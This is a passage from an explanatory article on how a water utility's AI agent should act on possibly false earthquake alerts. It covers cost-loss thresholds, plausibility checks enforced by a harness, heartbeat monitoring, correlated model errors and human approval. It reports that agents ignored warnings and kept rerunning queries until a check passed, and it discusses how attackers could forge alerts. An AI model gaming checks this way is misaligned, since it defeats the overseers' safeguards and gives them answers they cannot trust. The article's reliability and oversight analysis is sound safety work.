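or 9.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 90 percent. If the accelerometer stays quiet, the probability falls to about 0.5 percent.

A website that republishes the feed will agree with it whether the alert is true or false, so its agreement leaves the probability that the alert is true at 9 percent. Even occasional copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If a supposedly separate service repeats the feed one time in ten and otherwise works as well as the accelerometer, it will confirm about 11 percent of false alerts instead of 1 percent, and its agreement will raise the probability to only 46 percent. An agent that searches the web for confirmation will find many copies, so it has to trace each report back to the instrument that produced it.

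Querying the same source again doesn't help if the fault persists. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested agents on a database that returned wrong counts. The agents answered wrongly 74 percent of the time, and about as often when the harness sent every query twice. Automatic repetition also duplicated bookings, payments or messages made with the agents' other tools, on average more than twice per run. The utility can safely repeat a gauge reading, but repeating the command "lower the tank by one foot" would lower the tank by two feet.

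In the earlier example of a town 60 miles from the epicentre, the P-wave reaches the accelerometer 6 seconds after the alert, so waiting for the accelerometer to confirm the alert uses 6 of the 14 seconds of warning.

### A threshold for each action

The cost-loss rule gives each action its own threshold. The amounts below are invented.

| Action | Cost if the alert is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Threshold | What the harness requires |
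|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the pumps | $25 a minute | $20,000 | 1% if the alert lasts 8 minutes | The feed alone |
| Close the valve | $60,000 | $200,000 | 30% | The feed and the accelerometer |
| Drain the tank | $500,000 | $600,000 | 83% | A person's approval |

A false alert costs less when the response can be reversed quickly. The pumps can speed up again as soon as the sender withdraws the alert, so a false alert that lasts eight minutes, like Japan's in October 2026, costs $200. One that lasts 38 minutes costs $950 and raises the threshold to about 5 percent, which a 9 percent alert still exceeds. Closing the valve costs nearly the full amount at once, because a loss of pressure can draw dirty water into the pipes, and the utility then has to test the water however quickly it reopens the valve.

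It would be a mistake for the agent to drain the tank, even when both sources agree. The cost-loss rule would also allow this step, since the 90 percent probability is above the 83 percent threshold, but the rule doesn't account for the option of waiting. At 2,000 gallons a minute, draining takes more than four hours, so it cannot protect the tank from the earthquake in the alert. It could only help with aftershocks, and an engineer has time to inspect the tank before deciding whether to drain it.

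Waiting is harder to justify for the valve. Dan Ervin, whose firm was developing automatic valve controls, told a newspaper that early warning ensures the valve is fully closed before the shaking starts, according to Insurance Journal (2017). That matters if the shaking could jam the valve or cut its power. Otherwise, a short wait would lose little water. If broken pipes let out 5,000 gallons a minute, six more seconds of flow would lose 500 gallons, a thousandth of the tank.

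### Checks that the model cannot overrule

The harness can reject an alert for a magnitude above 9.5, and it can compare the tank's gauges with one another:

change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

If 2,000 gallons a minute flow into a tank and 3,000 flow out, it should lose 10,000 gallons in ten minutes. If the level gauge shows a loss of 100,000, that reading conflicts with the flow readings. After an earthquake, the cause may be a leak rather than a faulty gauge, so the harness should keep the reading and call an engineer.

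Dip and colleagues tested a similar check on databases. Some services ignore a search condition they do not recognise and return a normal-looking number. Of 15 public research services, 11 had at least one silent fault of this or a similar kind, and one count was 691 times too large. Suppose 30 of a district's 120 valves are closed, and an agent requests the number of closed valves. A service that ignores the word "closed" returns 120. The researchers' program, SilentGuard, then requests the number of valves that are not closed and the total number of valves. The closed and unclosed counts should add up to the total, but if the service returns 120 each time, they add up to 240.

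What the harness did after a failed check made an enormous difference. These are averages for seven open models:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn the model and allow it to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number (SilentGuard) | 1.7% |

Many models mentioned the warning but still gave the wrong number. Allowing models to give no answer helped some far more than others, leaving between 0 and 59 percent of answers wrong. Withholding the number worked for every model. For three GPT-5.6 models, it reduced wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 percent. It did not reduce accuracy when the data was correct.

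Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had a smaller effect, perhaps partly because it sent the agent corrective instructions instead of blocking its answer, though the two tests also used different faults. An early version used a model to judge whether each answer was made up, but it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, so the team moved most of the checking into code.

SilentGuard reduces wrong answers mainly by blocking answers, including correct ones. Correct answers in the faulty runs fell from 16 to 2 percent. On fault types that the researchers devised after finishing the program, wrong answers fell only from 61 to 24.5 percent. Another version, which calculated a replacement for each rejected number, got more answers right, but 49 of its replacements were wrong and were labeled as verified. The Japan Meteorological Agency had the same problem in 2025, when its software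 replaced out-of-range readings with old ones.

One of the simplest checks, rejecting any search term missing from a service's published list, worked well on real services. When the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong search term, 90 percent of the answers were wrong and 3.5 percent were correct. When the harness applied the check, wrong answers fell to 21 percent and correct answers rose to 71 percent, because the agents could fix the request.

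Ignoring a doubtful earthquake alert can mean missing a real earthquake, whereas answering "cannot be determined" in a report is safe. If an alert comes from the right sender but fails a plausibility check, the harness should slow the pumps, which costs about $200, and block the other two actions until a person has checked the alert.

### Old, withdrawn and missing alerts

The utility could set an expiry time and refuse to start any action on an alert that is more than five minutes old or dated in the future. Even in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the fault finishes rupturing in less than five minutes. With added safeguards such as retries and format checks, Mazumder and Lia's weakest agent still scored three or four out of ten on cases with outdated data. None of those safeguards compared the date with a limit, so the test confirms the problem but does not show whether an expiry time would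 fix it.

ShakeAlert (2025) tells companies that connect machines to its feed to plan for several earthquakes in quick succession and for a message labelled "Canceled", which should arrive within minutes of a false alert. After a cancellation, the utility's harness would return the pumps to normal speed unless another alert was active. It would leave the valve closed until staff had checked the pressure, since reopening it too fast could cause new damage. The agent would then correct any messages it had sent about the earthquake.

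The feed can also stop. ShakeAlert advises users to monitor its heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the connection is working, and to switch to another of its six servers if one fails. A form based on the Japan Meteorological Agency's guideline describes the same method and a second one, in which the receiver tests the connection itself.

The number of missed heartbeats that triggers an alarm is also a threshold. Suppose a heartbeat is due every 10 seconds and the network randomly loses 1 percent of them. Raising an alarm after one missed heartbeat would produce about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut that to about one every four months, and the utility would still detect a real failure in about 30 seconds.

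When the feed fails, the utility should keep pumping at normal speed, rely on its accelerometer and tell an operator, rather than stop everything. If a damaging earthquake strikes once in 50 years, the chance of one during an hour's outage is about 1 in 440,000. Slowing the pumps for that hour would cost $1,500 and prevent an average loss of about 5 cents. But if the feed fails during an alert, the earthquake may have cut the connection, so the pumps should stay slow until an operator has checked.

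The harness also has to give the agent a written message about the outage, so that the agent doesn't take an empty list to mean that nothing has happened. All the safeguards together raised the score of Mazumder and Lia's weakest agent on empty results from one case in ten to seven in ten.

| Safeguard | Incident | What it would probably have changed | Support from tests on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
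| Independent source | Nevada alert, 2025 | A sensor in Carson City would have contradicted the alert | Strong: agents recovered with correct new data and never with false data |
| Higher threshold for irreversible actions | Moonwell, 2026 | No forced sales until another source confirmed the price | None in these studies |
| Enforced plausibility check | Japan's magnitude 9.9, 2026 | The software would have discarded the estimate | Strong for database queries |
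| Expiry time | Quakebot, 2017 | No report of a 1925 earthquake, if future dates also failed | The problem, but not the remedy |
| Automatic retraction | Yurekuru, 2016 | Users would have learned sooner that the alert was false | Only tests of agents' memory |
| Rule for a silent feed | Venus, 2022 | No new loans against a frozen price | Partial |

A heartbeat shows only that the connection works, so it would not have exposed the fault at NTT Docomo in October 2026.

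### Where the comparison with warning systems fails

The utility is a favourable case because water and earthquakes obey physical laws. An agent can't use such laws to check whether a customer prefers football to blockchain, though consistency checks can partly make up for this. Dip and colleagues found that 61 of 84 documented operations in 13 public services allowed an exact check of some kind. But these checks show only that the service answered the query. The stored record may still be wrong, since the counts would add up even if someone had recorded a closed valve as open.

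A siren controller has few possible actions, but an agent with a command line can reach the same result in many ways. In one version of Dip and colleagues' harness, the agent could report only numbers that had passed a check, but it could still see the rejected ones. Some agents kept trying new queries until one passed, and a quarter of one model's answers were wrong. The utility should therefore build its limits into the valve's controller, where they apply to every command, because a list of forbidden commands would leave too many alternatives.

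For many agents, the base rate is also unknown. The Japan Meteorological Agency can count its right and wrong warnings over 16 years, but a company that has just given an agent access to its contractors' emails has no such record. With the detector from the earlier base-rate example, alarms are right about 1 percent of the time if events occur in 1 period in 100,000, and about 50 percent if they occur in 1 in 1,000. A company that knew only that the rate was in this range couldn't tell whether an alarm met the valve's 30 percent threshold. Until it has collected enough cases to estimate the rate, it should let the agent take only minor, reversible actions.

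Attackers make these probabilities unreliable. If one attacker controls both sources, an alert is no more likely to be real when they agree. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that a service could return false counts that add up if whoever controls it knows SilentGuard's check. Accelerometer readings are harder to fake, because an attacker would have to reach the sensor or its connection.

An attacker could also exploit the utility's caution by forging alerts. Each forged alert that slows the pumps costs only about $200, but hundreds would disrupt the supply. A daily limit on automatic slowdowns would contain the damage. Because a burst of real aftershocks could also reach that limit, the harness should then call an operator and continue to slow the pumps whenever the accelerometer also detects shaking.

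### Many agents with the same fault

Suppose 500 utilities use the same agent, and a certain kind of malformed alert has a 1 percent chance of making it close the valve. If the agents' errors were independent, each such alert would close about five valves, at a total cost of $300,000. If the agents all fail together, most of these alerts close no valves, but on average one in a hundred closes all 500, at a cost of $30 million. The average cost per alert is the same, but when all 500 valves close, no utility has a neighbour with water to spare.

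Using models from different companies is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

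Voting doesn't remove errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because the measure subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, which creates a correlation by itself. If half the events happened, two forecasters making independent random guesses with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would have errors that correlate at about 0.86.

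*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that people who rely on several models should measure whether they fail together, because the number of providers is a poor guide to this. Even models with unrelated weaknesses would receive the same false alert if they read the same feed. A separate accelerometer at each utility would help more, because a fault in the feed would not affect it.

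### Should a person have to approve?

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* makes the strongest official case for human control. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote it with seven partner agencies. It covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Its reasons include invented information, decisions that are hard to explain, and problems that escalate before operators notice them.

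A person can also use evidence the agent doesn't have. An engineer beside a pump, for example, can hear whether it is running. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI output with their own senses or with separate vibration, temperature and voltage readings. People may also notice a fault that nobody planned for. Fixed limits cover only what their designers expected, as SilentGuard's weaker results on new faults show.

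The main objection to requiring human approval is that a person may need longer than 15 seconds just to open the request. Approval fatigue is another problem. According to the guidance itself, false alarms tire operators and reliance on AI erodes their skills. Dip and colleagues argue for automatic limits, concluding that the harness should make the final decision on results that fail an exact check because only enforcement worked for every model. They did not compare enforcement with human review, so their results show that a model should not review its own work, but not that human reviewers are unnecessary.

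Supporters of automatic action also accept limits on it. Earthquake Warning California (2020) promotes automatic responses for electric utilities but advises against automatic shut-offs at substations that supply essential services for hospitals. *Access ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, from SDAO, an association of local public agencies in Oregon, requires automated actions in pilot projects to tolerate false, missed and late alerts and to have no potential to cause injury, damage or loss. The Japan Meteorological Agency's guideline separates automatic control from control through an operator according to the size of the effect and the role people play.

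By these standards, the utility can slow its pumps automatically and must leave the tank to an engineer. Only the valve is in dispute. Closing it fully would fail the pilot criteria, because a false alert would cause a loss, but closing it partly might pass. If the pipes had broken, a one-minute review would lose about 5,000 gallons, or 1 percent of the tank. The utility can accept that delay and ask for approval if someone is always on duty. If nobody answers within three minutes and the accelerometer has confirmed strong shaking, the harness should close the valve, because broken pipes would by then have drained 3 percent of the emergency water. Requiring approval in every case would leave an unstaffed site unprotected at night.

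### What official guidance and EU law require

The joint guidance, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, is voluntary. On data errors, it advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs and to compare its false alarms with the base rate of real events. It also recommends thresholds at which equipment returns to conventional automation or manual control. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency, the Japanese guideline, last revised in March 2024, asks earthquake-alert suppliers to disclose how their receivers detect a lost connection and when the receivers discard invalid messages.

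The EU's binding AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems on risk management, data quality and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary of the amended timetable, lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that closes valves to protect a town's water supply would probably count as high-risk, while one that only drafts maintenance reports probably would not.

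Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop the system, but the Act does not require a person to approve each action. Article 15 requires the system to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, including those that arise when it interacts with other systems. An organisation that uses the system is responsible for the quality of the input data only as far as it controls that data. A European utility would therefore have little legal responsibility for errors in a public earthquake feed, but the agent's provider would still have to design the agent to handle them.

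These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. It explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply.
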